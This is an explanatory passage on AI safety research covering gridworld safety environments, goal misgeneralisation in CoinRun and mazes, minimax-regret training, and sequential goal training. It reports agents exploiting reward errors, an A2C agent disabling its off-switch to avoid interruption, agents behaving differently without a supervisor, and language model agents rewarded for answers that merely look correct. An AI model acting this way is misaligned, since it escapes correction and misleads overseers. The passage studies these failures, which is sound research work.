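Value estimates that predicted what the agent will actually do, including exploration, would prevent the failures in the whisky and cliff examples. Better estimates might also help in the lava world, where the agent could keep away from the lava if its network estimated how uncertain its values were for the new layout. More accurate values for the old layout would not help. In the island environment, a safety critic could use the recorded distance to the water, but the agent would still need a way to act safely before the critic had learned.

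More accurate values would not help with the box, the boat race, the tomatoes or the absent supervisor. In each case the agent earned a high visible reward, and the error was in the reward. Fixing these problems requires a different reward, or a way for the agent to learn what people want beyond the reward they wrote down. Leike and colleagues suggest learning the reward from human feedback, but they note that an agent can also exploit small errors in a learned reward.

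In the off-switch environment, an agent that predicted its returns more accurately would be less safe. The direct route in the example has a true average return of −30, and A2C pressed the button because it learned from the returns it actually received. Rainbow left the button alone because its values ignored the interruptions.

In CoinRun, reducing the prediction error helps only on levels where the coin has been moved. A critic that values the end of the level is wrong on those levels, and training on them corrects it. In practice, it is hard to think of the right levels in advance.

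### Do toy environments say anything about larger systems?

Critics can object that the researchers built these failures in. The gridworlds score agents on something they cannot know, and CoinRun always put the coin at the end of the level. Leike and colleagues accept that the gridworlds are artificial and call them minimal checks. An agent that fails in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe somewhere more complicated, but passing is little evidence that an agent is safe. The environments also don't show how often such failures would happen in a system with more varied training.

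*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this objection with a theorem that applies to environments of any size. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may settle on it. If every level in deployment distinguishes the two goals, the same policy could earn almost nothing. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, having 2% of training levels distinguish the two goals was enough to make a large difference.

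An alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on that level. In the cheese maze, a policy that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If the final policy's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its return is also within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

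This guarantee is general, but it assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that those levels are available for training, and that the reward is correct on them. In experiments, which so far have used only small grids, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on random levels but did not always prevent goal misgeneralisation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training an agent on one goal after another, as developers now do with large AI models. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in 8-by-8 mazes, then trained some of them again on a different object. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

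The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For 89.7% of the pairs not used in fitting, a single score per object, fitted to an agent's other choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Testing an agent only on its latest task would not reveal these older preferences.

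Shape usually mattered more than colour. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns evidently depends on details of the images and training, so a designer can't use either result to predict which feature a larger network would rely on. Brown and Young deliberately chose a toy setting, and their link to large models is a motivation for the study rather than a finding.

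*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general argument that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. The argument applies to networks of any size. A larger model might be more likely to learn the intended goal, because it has learned more about what people usually mean, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

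*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes a possible parallel in language model agents to the coin and the end of the level. Training on human feedback may reward answers that look correct, which in most training examples are also correct. Over a long task, a small difference between looking correct and being correct could affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard is to score each step of the model's reasoning, but the review finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.
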